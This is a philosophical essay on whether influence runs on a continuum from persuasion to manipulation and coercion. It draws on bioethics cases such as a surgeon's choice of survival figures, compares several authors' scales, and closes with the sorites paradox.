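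Sorting influences by degree puts the suit near persuasion and the cruel husband near coercion, but it doesn't work in general. Suppose a student will fail her course without the extra credit her professor offers for attending a lecture. She will find the offer very hard to turn down. A friend who wants her to skip the lecture tells her a clumsy lie, which she half believes and could easily ignore. The offer influences her much more strongly than the lie does, but she has grounds to complain about the lie and not the offer.

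Another remedy is to add more points to the line, as Oxman and colleagues do with informing and recommending, by which they mean advising a decision for explicit reasons. Fleisje adds convincing to their scale, and she illustrates recommending with another of her recorded consultations. A pregnant woman had once had surgery to remove growths from her womb, and labour would raise her risk of a life-threatening rupture. The doctor advised a caesarean, but told her that if she really wanted a vaginal birth, they would try for one. She and her partner chose the caesarean. If she had declined and he had kept arguing, the conversation would, in Fleisje's terms, have moved on to convincing and perhaps to persuading. Her scale can therefore also describe how a consultation escalates over time.

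These stops are useful for describing conversations, but they all lie at the gentle end. Fleisje agrees that the manipulation category is too wide, since a deliberate lie is very different from a tone of voice, but she leaves it as it is because others have written so much about it. It is also unclear whether control rises steadily from one stop to the next. A patient who takes a one-sentence recommendation on trust may have left the whole decision to her doctor, while one who listens to twenty minutes of argument may have learned enough to disagree. The doctor seems to try harder to bring about a particular choice as he moves from informing to persuading, but trying harder is not the same as having more control over the choice.

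Reasons can also mislead, which is a further problem for the persuasion end of the line. Brown (2024), in *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, discusses Craig, who has a chronic condition and a doctor enthusiastic about assistive technologies. The doctor says a lot about their benefits and little about their drawbacks. Everything he says may be true and relevant, but Craig still gets a lopsided picture. Brown concludes that persuasion aims at a particular outcome and can be manipulative, and that only informing has no such aim. In the invented scores, Craig's doctor gets a mark for damage to understanding, even though persuasion should be the zero point. Faden and Beauchamp could reclassify his influence as manipulation, since they count slanting and withholding information as manipulative. But people who argue for something seldom give equal time to the other side,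 so much of what usually passes for rational persuasion would also have to move to the middle, which already covers many kinds of influence.

Blumenthal-Barby instead splits the territory into kinds and drops the word "manipulation" altogether, because it carries a moral judgement that many cases don't deserve. She has five categories:

- **Reason and argument.**
- **Influence that bypasses reasoning**, often without the person's awareness, such as defaults, the wording of a risk, or subconscious cues.
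- **Influence that counters reasoning**, such as social pressure or playing on fears and desires. People often notice this kind.
- **Omission** of information or options.
- **Force or severe threats.**

This scheme has a category that describes what the doctor did when she concealed the diet, and it separates the husband's flattery from a subliminal message. The categories can overlap. An offer of money for joining a weight-loss programme gives people a reason to consider, and it also excites a desire. Social influence can fall into different categories depending on context. Someone who hears that 86 percent of people wear seat belts, and buckles up without thinking, has had his reasoning bypassed. If his boss announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers and he feels he had better get the shot, the social pressure is in plain view, and it counters his reasoning. Blumenthal-Barby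 admits that the scheme is neither complete nor neat. She also concedes that a fear or a desire may favour the same choice as a person's reasons, which probably makes the third category the weakest.

More importantly, she stops drawing moral conclusions from the categories and asks questions about the particular case. Three concern autonomy: whether the influence significantly blocks or burdens the person's options, whether the person knows that someone is influencing them and how, and what they think, or would think, about this kind of influence in this setting. The others concern the relationship: what the person could reasonably expect from the influencer, what the influencer owes them, and whether the influence would damage the relationship, for instance by implying that they aren't capable of deciding.

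The questions work well on the cases that caused problems for the continuum. The professor blocks no options, hides nothing and does something that students expect of professors. The doctor who conceals the diet fails on awareness, and she owes her patient the information. The questions also separate cases that any scale of strength would treat as the same. In one pair, two doctors each show a patient the same vivid video of what might happen without surgery. One shows it humbly, thinking that it will convey the consequences better than talking would. The other shows it because he thinks the patient is an idiot who would respond only to fear, and the patient can tell. Blumenthal-Barby objects only to the second doctor, because he damages the patient's trust. In her other examples, people put up with a shop that displays its expensive goods prominently, and with a wife who buys her tool-loving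 husband a new lawn mower in the hope that he will mow the lawn. But they may well object to a doctor who wants a woman to take a preventive drug and chooses to quote a relative risk of breast cancer because it sounds more alarming than the absolute risk.

A person's attitude to an influence can be hard to determine because it depends on how someone describes it to her. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient about survival rates but not death rates. The patient may resent this if she hears that the surgeon wanted to make her more likely to agree, but she may be quite happy with it if she hears that the surgeon wanted to avoid frightening her and thought the operation best suited her values. Blumenthal-Barby recognizes this problem and suggests asking whether the patient is satisfied on the whole. That is sensible, but satisfaction on the whole comes in degrees, as does "significantly" in the question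 about options. Blumenthal-Barby also offers no rule for cases in which the six answers conflict.

### Asking what kind of influence it was

Blumenthal-Barby treats what the influencer owes the other person as one question among six. In *Voluntariness of consent to research*, Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman make it part of the definition of an involuntary decision. Drawing on the law of informed consent, they hold that an influence makes a decision involuntary only if it is external, intentional, illegitimate and causally linked to the choice.

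They require the influence to be external, meaning that it comes from outside the person. Confusion, fear or unreasonable hope may make a choice incompetent or unwise, but not involuntary. They cite a man who said that hallucinated voices had forced him to confess to a murder. The US Supreme Court let the confession stand because he had no evidence that the police had coerced him. The influence must also be intentional, which excludes poverty and the lack of other treatment, except perhaps in extraordinary cases. Otherwise, they argue, no poor person could ever consent to research, and neither could anyone who works at an academic medical centre. Under the causal condition, a threat doesn't invalidate the consent of someone who had intended to join the study anyway, however badly the person who made the threat behaved.

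Legitimacy is the condition that a scale of control does not measure. A wife might tell her husband that she will leave him unless he gets treatment for his drinking by entering a research study. Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman think she may have the right to say this, because spouses are generally free to end a marriage and have a lot of latitude in influencing each other. A doctor has no right to tell a patient that she will stop caring for him unless he enters the study, because she has taken on his care and owes him loyalty to his interests. The husband may find the threat harder to resist, since he may dread losing his wife far more than the patient dreads finding another doctor. But only the patient's consent is invalid, because only the doctor's threat is illegitimate.

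The example is less clear when a spouse wants something other than treatment for drinking. Osamor and Grady describe a woman whose partner threatens to leave unless she has breast reconstruction. He is free to leave her, but it doesn't follow that he may use the threat of leaving to get her to have surgery. Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman allow that families can go too far, and they say that nobody may threaten to withhold a relative's disability cheque to get her into a study. But the four conditions don't settle many of the cases in between, because those depend on what partners may demand of each other. The answer may also depend partly on the people who receive the consent. Kiener (2020) argues in *Consent and Living Organ Donation* that when other people press someone to donate an organ, whether the consent is voluntary depends critically on the role of the surgeon and the medical team,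 and not only on the pressure.

Legitimacy can change even when the influence, the speaker and the listener stay the same. *Choosing how to decide*, a paper on end-of-life care, argues that a doctor's recommendation for or against assisted dying can be undue influence if the patient hasn't agreed to receive one, but isn't undue if the patient has validly agreed. The paper compares this to hypnosis, which bypasses reason just as thoroughly when the person has asked for it.

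People wanted a scale of influence partly to find out which influences are objectionable, but the word "illegitimate" may already assume the answer. Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman call an influence illegitimate if the person has no right to exert it under generally accepted moral norms. The philosopher Allen Wood, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns against building moral verdicts into words such as "coercion" and "manipulation" in the way that "murder" means wrongful killing. He would use them for objective facts that might then give us a reason to condemn someone.

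Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman consider the doctor's threat illegitimate because it violates her duty of loyalty to the patient, which exists before anyone mentions a study. That reason doesn't depend on the consent being involuntary, so the definition isn't circular. Because she had no right to make the threat, the consent doesn't count, and enrolling the patient without valid consent wrongs him a second time. The argument derives a moral conclusion from a different moral premise, which makes it no more suspicious than most moral arguments.

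The reasoning is shakier for offers. Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman regard most offers as legitimate, since people are free to decline them. But they say that if an offer is so large that someone ignores or undervalues the risks of a study, most commentators would consider it undue influence "and hence illegitimate". The researcher hasn't broken any earlier promise to the volunteer. The offer is illegitimate because of how much it affects the volunteer's judgement, so here the degree of influence determines its kind. Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman add that there is no consensus on when an offer becomes undue influence, and probably no universally valid way of finding out.

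The appeal to accepted norms also causes trouble. One worry Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman mention is research in traditional societies, where a woman may be wholly subordinate to her husband or a tribal leader. Suppose everyone in her village accepts that a husband may order his wife to join a study. His order is then legitimate by the village's norms, so under a literal reading of the definition, her obedience is voluntary. Appelbaum and his colleagues presumably don't intend this, but to avoid it they would need norms that hold whether or not the village accepts them.

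Kiener's account of consent comes closer to supplying these. He holds that an influence is illegitimate when the person receiving consent wrongs the person giving it by violating a claim she has on him. In medicine, she has a claim to respect for her autonomy and to care for her well-being. His test cases show that a legitimate influence can be harder to resist than an illegitimate one. If somebody who needs money for the mortgage is offered a million pounds for a sofa, refusing is close to impossible, yet the sale is valid. If the buyer threatens a beating, the seller's consent is invalid, even if she finds threats easier to resist than money. His case of Alan is less convincing. Alan tells the public that everyone ought to volunteer for research but has never done so himself. A resentful investigator surprises him on live television and asks him to join a trial. Alan is a seasoned interviewee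 who sees what is happening and could talk his way out of it, but he is tired and says yes. Kiener holds that the consent is invalid because the investigator set a trap and failed in his duty not to sabotage a volunteer's decision. Plenty of people would say that Alan behaved foolishly but did consent. Kiener allows that such consent could count as voluntary outside medicine, so his verdict depends heavily on what investigators owe volunteers.

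The wider dispute is over whether any morally neutral account of voluntary consent can work. Nelson, Beauchamp and colleagues claim neutrality as a merit of their theory in *The concept of voluntary consent*. Wertheimer (2012) argues in *Voluntary Consent* that a neutral concept can't explain when and why consent is invalid, and the cases of the spouse and the doctor are good evidence for his view. If the two threats are equally frightening, a neutral account has to treat both men's consent alike. One can accept that the husband's consent is involuntary and look elsewhere for a reason why the researchers may still enrol him. That seems possible, but then calling a consent involuntary no longer settles whether it is good enough to act on. Mandava and Millum openly give a moral definition of manipulation, as influence that disrespects autonomy without being coercion, because they want to know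 which ways of recruiting people are acceptable. They don't much mind that this departs from everyday usage. Even so, they don't think that all disrespectful influence invalidates consent. The passer-by with the flower knows what she is giving and to whom, and she can still walk away, so by their account her donation is valid even though the Hare Krishna member wronged her a little.

Sorting influences by kind doesn't get rid of degrees either. Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman say that voluntariness "occurs along a spectrum". They interviewed a thirty-six-year-old man whose boss had suggested that he join a treatment study for his substance abuse. He rated the pressure five out of ten for importance and five out of ten for unfairness, and reckoned that half of his motivation came from himself and half from wanting to please the boss. He was also extremely pleased to be in the study. The boss's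 influence was external and intentional, moderately illegitimate, and about half the cause of his joining. The four conditions don't specify how much illegitimacy or causation is enough to make a choice involuntary. Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman rely on the law's presumption that a choice is voluntary unless all four conditions are clearly met, and by that rule his consent stands.

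## What do later accounts grade instead of control?

Several writers still treat influence as a matter of degree but grade it by something other than control. Depending on the writer, this is force, how much room the influence leaves for thought, how strongly it works on the feelings, or how far one person handles another like a machine. Their scales differ most over mild influences, so a mild case is useful for comparing them.

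The surgeon who quotes the 90 percent survival rate and leaves out the deaths is such a case. Suppose she thinks her patient should have the operation, picks that figure because she knows it makes people more likely to agree, and he signs the form.

### Force, and how easy it is to refuse

Feinberg's "spectrum of force" grades influences by how much force they involve, from compulsion and coercion down through manipulation and persuasion to simple requests. Compulsion leaves a person no choice at all, as when guards carry a prisoner to his cell. Feinberg accepts a cut-off between forcing someone to act and merely getting him to act, but he places it only roughly, somewhere around manipulation or persuasion. So one manipulator may force her victim to act while another merely gets him to act. It is odder that persuasion might count as force, but perhaps relentless persuasion can, for example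 when a man argues with his wife until three in the morning and she gives in so that she can sleep.

The surgeon forces nobody, and her patient would probably feel more pressure from a blunt request to sign. But almost any influence that works by stealth rates low on a scale of force, as it did on a scale of pressure. Cohen, who lists Feinberg among the writers who put manipulation on a continuum with coercion, gives the example of somebody who asks whether Nicky is at home and is told that she isn't home on Wednesdays. This is true, but it isn't Wednesday, and the speaker knows that the person asking thinks it is.

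Yashar Saghai, a bioethicist who wrote about nudges in 2013, stays closer to Faden and Beauchamp. He asks when a nudge leaves a person substantially free of control, and answers that it does so when she could easily resist it if she didn't want to go along. He sets three conditions for this:

- She is able to notice the pressure on her.
- She is able to hold back the inclination that the influence has set off.
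- Nothing in the influence or the situation makes it much harder for her to use these two abilities.

Saghai still measures control, with persuasion and coercion at the ends, and he accepts a cut-off. But he looks at what a person is able to do rather than what she does. A nudge can work on someone who never notices it and still leave her free, provided she could have noticed it. The man whose doctor never mentioned the change of diet couldn't have noticed anything, so Saghai's conditions explain what was wrong in his case better than a simple test of pressure does.

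The surgeon's patient seems able to resist the framing easily. He has time to think, and any adult can work out that if ninety patients in a hundred survive, ten don't. But he may not think to do the subtraction, especially while a surgeon is talking about his chest. Almost every framing effect is easy to resist if "able" means only that a person can do the arithmetic, but far fewer are if it means that the person is likely to think of doing it.

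### Enough reflection

Cass Sunstein, who introduced nudges with Thaler, proposes in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't make sufficient use of people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. Fair persuasion makes good use of that capacity by giving people facts and reasons, while subliminal advertising bypasses it. Other influences fall between them, and he warns against treating manipulation as all or nothing.

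Coercion fits badly on this scale of reflection. A robber who says "your money or your life" needs his victim to think, at least briefly, and Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) describes coercion as transparent and blunt. The robber would therefore stand quite near the honest persuader. He belongs at the far end only if the scale instead measures lost agency, as Sunstein's continuum does, with coercion as its endpoint.

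The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering nearly everything. Without it, a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice would be a manipulator, and so would a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by describing the lives of particular couples. The word leaves open how much reflection is enough, and Sunstein thinks it should, because the answer depends on the decision. A warning about deer on a remote road is clearly not manipulative, while a vivid presentation about the advantages of a particular mortgage is borderline. He doesn't leave the matter to the chooser's own opinion, since somebody either engaged her judgement or didn't. A good excuse doesn't change the classification either. Police officers who trick a would-be kidnapper are manipulating him, even though they are right to do it.

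Some of Sunstein's examples resemble the surgeon's sentence. Suppose officials warn that people who don't change some habit will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when it would rise from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. Sunstein counts this as at least mild manipulation, because the officials chose to describe the risk as tripling for how alarming that sounds. He is more lenient with officials who tell people what they will lose by not conserving energy instead of what they would gain by conserving it. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, but they can still assess the overall effect. The surgeon's patient can also work out the missing number, so by this reasoning she manipulates him slightly, if at all.

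For Sunstein, a person's motives might affect whether her influence counts as manipulation. When American banks needed customers to opt in to costly overdraft programmes, some urged them not to "lose" their protection. Sunstein finds it reasonable to call this manipulation, partly because the banks were acting in their own interest. Motive matters even more in his moral judgements. He accepts mild manipulation on welfare grounds if the manipulator is benign and well informed, but not if she is malign or ignorant. He objects to strong manipulation even by a benign person, because it offends autonomy and dignity.

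Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, argues for a moral right against manipulation but is cautious about a legal one, because a general ban could be too vague and too broad. He would start by prohibiting the most egregious practices. He thinks some manipulators are thieves, and his examples include hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. An approximate definition is enough for this purpose, because a legislature can ban a particular practice without deciding the borderline cases. Sunstein intends his own definitions to capture an important set of cases, not every case.

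In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein describes a service that people can join with one click but can leave only by travelling somewhere inconvenient for repeated meetings. A court could apply a rule that leaving must be as easy as joining without asking how much anyone had reflected. In *> 50 Shades* (2016), a reply to Sunstein's earlier article, Alba and Zheng reported that problems of definition had made it hard to offer usable policy advice. This difficulty is serious for a general ban on manipulation but much smaller for a rule about cancelling subscriptions.

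In the same conversation he calls manipulation a form of trickery, and he demonstrates it by telling the interviewer that he has worked on the book for fifteen years, that if people don't like it he will be so sad he doesn't know how he'll cope, and that he has two children and two dogs. The example doesn't fit "trickery" very well, because a guilt trip can work on someone who sees exactly what is going on.

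### A pull on the feelings

The philosopher Alexander Fischer treats guilt trips as a central case of manipulation. He defines manipulation as deliberately working on someone's feelings so that an option looks pleasant or unpleasant, while leaving the person at least minimally free to refuse. His continuum runs from rational persuasion to coercion, and people decide less freely as the influence gets closer to coercion. He thinks any division between neighbouring parts is rather arbitrary, but he keeps a limit at the coercive end, since an influence that left no freedom would no longer be manipulation.

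Fischer separates objectionable from unobjectionable manipulation by what accompanies it. Deceit, stealth, selfishness and harm can all make manipulation worse, but he argues that none of them is essential to it. When Shakespeare's Iago destroys Othello by making him jealous, his manipulation has all four. A lonely grandmother who asks in a pitiful voice when you are finally going to visit is also manipulating you, but she hides nothing and does little harm. According to legend, Frederick the Great tricked hungry Prussians into wanting to eat potatoes by having soldiers guard a potato field, which made the crop seem valuable and helped to feed people.

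On this account, the surgeon manipulates her patient if she chose her words to make the operation feel safe. This is probably unobjectionable, since he remains free and she has his interests at heart, though she has kept something from him. But the survival figure may have only directed his attention towards living, without affecting his feelings, in which case Fischer's definition doesn't apply. It is hard to believe that this difference decides whether she manipulated him. The doctor who didn't mention the diet also stirred no feelings, and what she did was worse than the grandmother's sigh.

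### Working a person like a machine

Cohen's *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025) offers the widest of these scales. Cohen begins with examples from an ordinary morning and counts them all as manipulations. A parent has set the alarm clock ten minutes fast to create a sense of urgency. The toothpaste contains a white pigment only to suggest cleanliness. The parent's small daughter won't change out of her pyjamas, so the parent says that dressing faster than a grown-up will show that she is one. The parent then texts a colleague a somewhat more dramatic reason for being late than the real one, and gives the grouchy landlord on the stairs a big smile.

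He then looks for what they share and finds that the available definitions cover too much or too little. If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, it includes smiling at a clerk to get better service, which most people wouldn't call manipulative. (He does count the smile at the landlord, presumably because the tenant is managing a particular man's temper.) The philosopher Robert Noggle suggests that manipulators lead people into beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of certain ideals. Cohen's counterexample is a shrewd beggar who follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money in front of his children, when the father's hand is already in his pocket. The father believes in charity and wants to set an example, so he makes no mistake by his own standards when he gives, but the beggar has still manipulated him.

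A person can also mislead someone without manipulating him. In another of Cohen's cases, a grumpy man called Smith is waiting to cross the street when a passerby asks whether it leads to the market. Smith knows that the truth might start a conversation, so he says "No clue!" He lies, but he gives no thought to the passerby's mind and has no plan for him.

The beggar understood how the father worked, while Smith didn't care how the passerby worked. This difference suggests the quantity Cohen (2025) wants to measure, which is how closely an act fits the image of operating a machine. *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* argues that to see an act as manipulation is to see it through this image. A conceptual metaphor is a way of understanding one thing in terms of another, as when people talk about spending time. The image suits the word, since people also manipulate levers and heavy machinery.

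Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, a later chapter of the book, names ten criteria that go into the concept:

- the kind of intention behind the influence
- the intensity of that intention
- getting into the other person's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- lack of transparency
- the effect on the other person
- influencing for the influencer's own sake
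- making the other person a pawn in a grand plan
- a low expectation, in that setting, that anyone will try to influence you

None of the ten criteria is necessary. Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that its instances resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. Felicia Ackerman had already argued that no fixed set of features defines manipulation. The more criteria an act meets, the closer it comes to a typical case. Smith meets hardly any, but the beggar meets many, since he reads the father, picks a moment of weakness, hides his preparation and wants the money for himself.

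This is why Cohen finds no clear boundary between manipulation and persuasion. In his view, argument usually comes mixed with other kinds of influence, because people who give reasons also choose a tone, a moment and an order in which to give them. Such a mixture can be ordinary, but as its features gradually change, people at some point start to perceive it as manipulation. Each case therefore has a threshold, though no formula locates it, because the features can combine in countless ways and people have to judge each combination by perception. Cohen accepts that people will sometimes disagree about particular cases, and considers some of this disagreement legitimate.

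One of Cohen's examples shows how small a change can turn honest advice into manipulation. David wants to get to know a friend of Dina's, who will probably come to a party if Dina does. Dina asks him whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her that people she ought to meet will be there. Cohen does not consider this manipulation. In another version, Dina has been interested in David, and he knows it. He approaches her himself and gives her the same good reasons to go. Cohen considers this manipulation, although the advice is still honest and useful to her.

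Cohen's scale ends with someone like Iago, who gets another person to want what Iago has planned for them. Coercion isn't further along the scale, because a mugger can threaten almost anyone in almost the same words without knowing what his victim is like. He also overcomes his victim's resistance, whereas a manipulator undermines it.

An account that relies on perception has to leave the judgement to an onlooker who knows the facts, because the target often perceives nothing. Even two well-informed onlookers may perceive the same act differently. The ten criteria also have no weights, so they leave many pairs of acts unranked, for the same reason that pressure and damage to understanding did.

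Cohen also denies that manipulation is inherently bad. His beggar example supports this, because a successful manipulation need not leave its target worse off by the target's own standards. In another example, a friend can't bring herself to decide, although everybody can see which option is best by her own standards and that she will end up choosing it. Because the offer might lapse, the manipulator rushes and irritates her until she shouts that she'll take it. Cohen also points to psychoanalysis as Freud described it, in which the therapist takes on the role of the patient's parent and draws out feelings of love to uncover what the patient is hiding. Noggle regards conditioning that brings a patient's desires into line with her own beliefs as therapy rather than manipulation, but Cohen thinks a treatment can be both.

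He adds that it is healthy to give in to other people sometimes. They may see things they can't explain at the moment, and someone who could be moved only by argument would be difficult to live with. This is a sensible defence of being open to influence, but it does less to defend people who exploit that openness.

If the pyjamas and toothpaste cases are manipulation, then most manipulation does little harm, and manipulation isn't typically bad. But that conclusion depends heavily on which acts count as manipulation. Someone who would call the beggar a manipulator but not the parent could accept everything Cohen observes about that morning and still think manipulation is typically shabby.

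### One sentence, three operations

Cohen would probably regard the surgeon as a mild manipulator. He says that a person who mentions an option first, knowing that this makes people more likely to choose it, is manipulating them through a cognitive bias, and the surgeon's choice of figure works similarly. She hides what she is doing, but she acts for the patient's sake and has no larger scheme for him. The patient has not reasoned badly. Cohen defends the cafeteria customer who takes the salad in front of him, because anyone with limited time and attention has to rely on what stands out.

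The table applies each scale to two variations of the case to show how the scales differ. The surgeon says the same words in both. In the first, the patient is already drowsy from medication and has two minutes to decide. In the second, the patient is alert and has a week, but the surgeon doubts that the patient needs the operation and wants the fee.

| What the scale measures | Good intentions, a week to decide | Good intentions, drowsy patient | Surgeon wants the fee, a week to decide |
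|---|---|---|---|
| Force (Feinberg) | No force | No force | No force |
| Ease of refusal (Saghai) | Free of control | Probably controlling | Free of control |
| Engaged reflection (Sunstein) | Slight manipulation at most, acceptable | Stronger manipulation, open to objection | Slight manipulation or more, unacceptable |
| Pull on the feelings (Fischer) | Probably manipulation, unobjectionable | Less freedom left, so more worrying | Objectionable manipulation |
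| Likeness to operating a machine (Cohen) | Weak | Stronger | Stronger |

These accounts differ most clearly over the fee. It makes no difference to Saghai's verdict, because the patient can refuse a greedy surgeon as easily as a kind one. Sunstein and Fischer consider it mainly when they judge the act morally. For Cohen, it helps determine whether the surgeon manipulated the patient at all. Ordinary speech seems to support Cohen. A patient who was happy with the conversation and later learns about the fee may well say that the surgeon manipulated him, though nothing about his own thinking that day has changed. But the fee has no bearing on whether he was free to refuse, which depends on his alertness and his week.

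### What a neutral word gives up

The main objection to these wide scales is that calling an act manipulation is usually a criticism of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. One of the encyclopedia's examples is making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's. If the word also covers white toothpaste and a smile on the stairs, someone who complains that her husband manipulates her can be told that everybody does. That reply would be true on Cohen's account, but it would ignore her criticism of him.

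Defenders of a neutral concept can answer that people don't always use the word as an accusation. Fischer cites a survey he carried out with a colleague from marketing, in which a representative group did not think manipulation was necessarily wrong, deceptive or harmful, but did think it called for some watchfulness. It also makes sense to say that a man manipulated his wife into seeing a doctor and was right to do it. Cohen adds that it is reasonable to look for a neutral account before trying one with a moral judgement built in, and he thinks a neutral one works.

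These answers show that manipulation can be justified, but not that the word is neutral. People want a justification when they hear that a man manipulated his wife into seeing a doctor, but not when they hear that he persuaded her. Sunstein defines manipulation before judging it and allows that a doctor might manipulate a patient for good reasons. But he expects his preferred definitions to contain something like an explanation of why manipulation is presumptively wrong, namely that it doesn't respect a person's ability to choose. He can do this only because the word "sufficiently" excludes the cheerful friend, so a good deal depends on the vaguest word in his definition.

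Cohen can't quite recover the criticism by reserving it for acts high on his scale, because a devoted therapist may influence a patient's thinking more deeply, and with a more intense intention, than a careless swindler influences a victim's. An act high on the scale is a clearer case of manipulation, but it may still be good. Someone criticizing the surgeon in Cohen's terms therefore has to say what was wrong with her conduct, for instance that she wanted the fee and kept the death rate from a man who trusted her. This complaint is more informative than "she manipulated me", and the surgeon can't answer it by pointing out that everyone manipulates.

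## Does the lack of a sharp cut-off erase the difference between persuasion and manipulation?

The surgeon can also ask what entitles her critics to call her sentence manipulative when nobody can say exactly where careful wording stops and manipulation starts. People can make this reply about almost any word that applies by degrees, and philosophers have long studied it as the sorites argument.

The original version of the sorites paradox concerns a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a second grain won't make it one. If two grains aren't a heap, neither are three. After enough of these steps, a million grains aren't a heap either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), scholars usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC, and the name comes from the Greek word for heap. The argument works just as well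 in reverse. A million grains are a heap, and removing one grain never destroys a heap, so a single grain is a heap. If both versions are sound, every pile both is and isn't a heap.

A sorites argument needs a series that begins with a clear case of a term and ends with a clear opposite. The members have to vary along a dimension that determines whether the term applies, and each step has to be too small to seem to matter.

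### A doctor who keeps recommending

A doctor recommends a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to a patient who is free to refuse. This isn't manipulation, and repeating the advice once doesn't make it so. But if one more recommendation never turns advice into manipulation, then a thousand recommendations aren't manipulation either. That conclusion seems wrong if she has called him every morning for nearly three years and he fills the prescription to stop the calls.

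The argument also runs in reverse. A thousand recommendations are manipulation. If *n* + 1 recommendations are manipulation, then so are *n*, since one phone call can't make the difference. So the doctor was already manipulating her patient when she first gave her advice.

The example works only if, in each version, the patient agrees after the last recommendation and not before, because Faden and Beauchamp count only successful influence as manipulation. The doctor must also have no reasons left to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists continual nagging among the tactics that people can reasonably call manipulation, but it doesn't count someone who keeps offering rational arguments after hearing that they are unwelcome, who is merely a pest. The doctor with the statin only repeats her sentence, which works by wearing her patient down. Michael Cholbi, whom the encyclopedia cites,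 points out that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. This would explain how the same sentence can be advice at first and manipulation three years later.

People might draw any of these conclusions from the two chains:

- There is no difference between persuasion and manipulation.
- There is a difference, but any line between them is arbitrary.
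- All influence is manipulative.

The reverse chain leads towards the claim that all influence is manipulative, but it covers only recommendations, so the general claim would need a similar chain for every other kind of influence. Because the chains work equally well in both directions, a reader may conclude instead that there is no difference between persuasion and manipulation.

### Who has argued this way

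Few people have argued in print for either extreme conclusion on the grounds that the steps between persuasion and manipulation are small. People in forum discussions sometimes say that no sharp boundary separates influence from manipulation, but this is consistent with thinking that the methods along the way are distinct. In *Manipulation in politics*, Noggle (2021) calls the task of distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, coercion and physical force "both important and difficult", which suggests that he thinks they differ. Cohen denies that there is a clear boundary but still recognises clear cases at both ends.

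The evolutionary psychologist David M. Buss uses "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for "influence". By that usage, all influence is manipulation, but only because he has chosen to use the word that way for scientific purposes. It doesn't follow that a doctor who gives plain advice has done anything a patient would complain about.

Some defenders of nudges have come closest to denying a difference in practice. A doctor has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first. They argue that since she can't avoid pointing the patient in some direction, she doesn't manipulate him by choosing the direction deliberately. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just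 as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. The example is a good answer to the argument from inevitability, but it doesn't settle whether the doctor manipulated her patient, since she may have nudged him towards an operation he would have chosen anyway.

The closest published parallel to the doctor's series comes from the debate about free will. Derk Pereboom imagines four versions of a man, Plum, who decides to kill somebody. In two versions, scientists manipulate Plum's brain to produce the decision. In another, the training practices of his community lead him to it. In the last, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't free when scientists manipulate him, and that no step from there to the ordinary man makes a significant difference, so the ordinary man isn't free either. Michael McKenna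 replies that one can equally well start with the ordinary man and work back, concluding that even the Plum whose brain scientists manipulate decides freely.

Amaya argues in *"Free Will" is Vague* that Pereboom's series of cases is a sorites. Freedom comes in degrees, with no sharp threshold for having enough of it, so a judgement that is true of one case may stop being true somewhere along a series of similar cases. The series therefore proves nothing in either direction. Pereboom had already rejected this reading. He says that nothing that could matter for moral responsibility varies between his cases, so his argument doesn't rely on the differences being small. Amaya answers that the amount of outside influence on Plum does vary, and that it bears on Plum's freedom.

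Whoever is right about Plum, Pereboom's distinction is useful for the doctor. Someone who thinks persuasion and manipulation are the same because both cause people to act has to defend the view that nothing else about an influence matters. His argument doesn't rely on small steps, so counting phone calls won't help him defend it. The verdict on Plum also doesn't transfer easily to a nagged patient, because philosophers of free will mostly use "manipulation" for reprogramming most or all of a person's mind.

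### What goes wrong in the chain

Both chains rely on a general premise about steps, such as "for every *n*, if *n* recommendations are not manipulation, then *n* + 1 are not." The logician George Boolos noticed that such a premise is suspect even before anyone builds a chain with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that this is because the premise implies absurd statements along with the plausible ones. This one implies that if one recommendation isn't manipulation, then a thousand aren't, so nobody who believes that a thousand are manipulation should accept it.

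But rejecting the premise that one more call never makes the difference is uncomfortable too, because then apparently some call does. Perhaps fourteen recommendations are innocent and fifteen are manipulation. That sounds ridiculous, and the main theories of vagueness deal with it in different ways.

In *Vagueness*, Timothy Williamson argues that there is a grain of sand whose removal turns a heap into something else, but that we can never know which grain it is. If he is right, the step premise is false, and one particular phone call takes the doctor over the line between persuasion and manipulation. We can't find out which call, partly because the meaning of "manipulation" depends on how everyone who uses the word is disposed to use it, and nobody could gather all that information or work out what follows from it.

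Williamson also argues that a correct judgment about a case right next to the line is correct only by luck, and so isn't knowledge. Suppose the line falls between fourteen and fifteen calls, and a nurse says that fourteen calls aren't manipulation. She is right, but fourteen and fifteen are so alike that she would have said the same about fifteen and been wrong. Knowledge of this kind needs a margin for error. The nurse can know that three calls aren't manipulation, because she would still be right if she were off by one.

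This explains our ignorance well if the line exists, but many philosophers doubt that it exists, since nobody who says "manipulation" has the number fourteen in mind. Williamson can reply that no theory lets us calculate what a word means from the way people use it, so it is unfair to demand this only of his.

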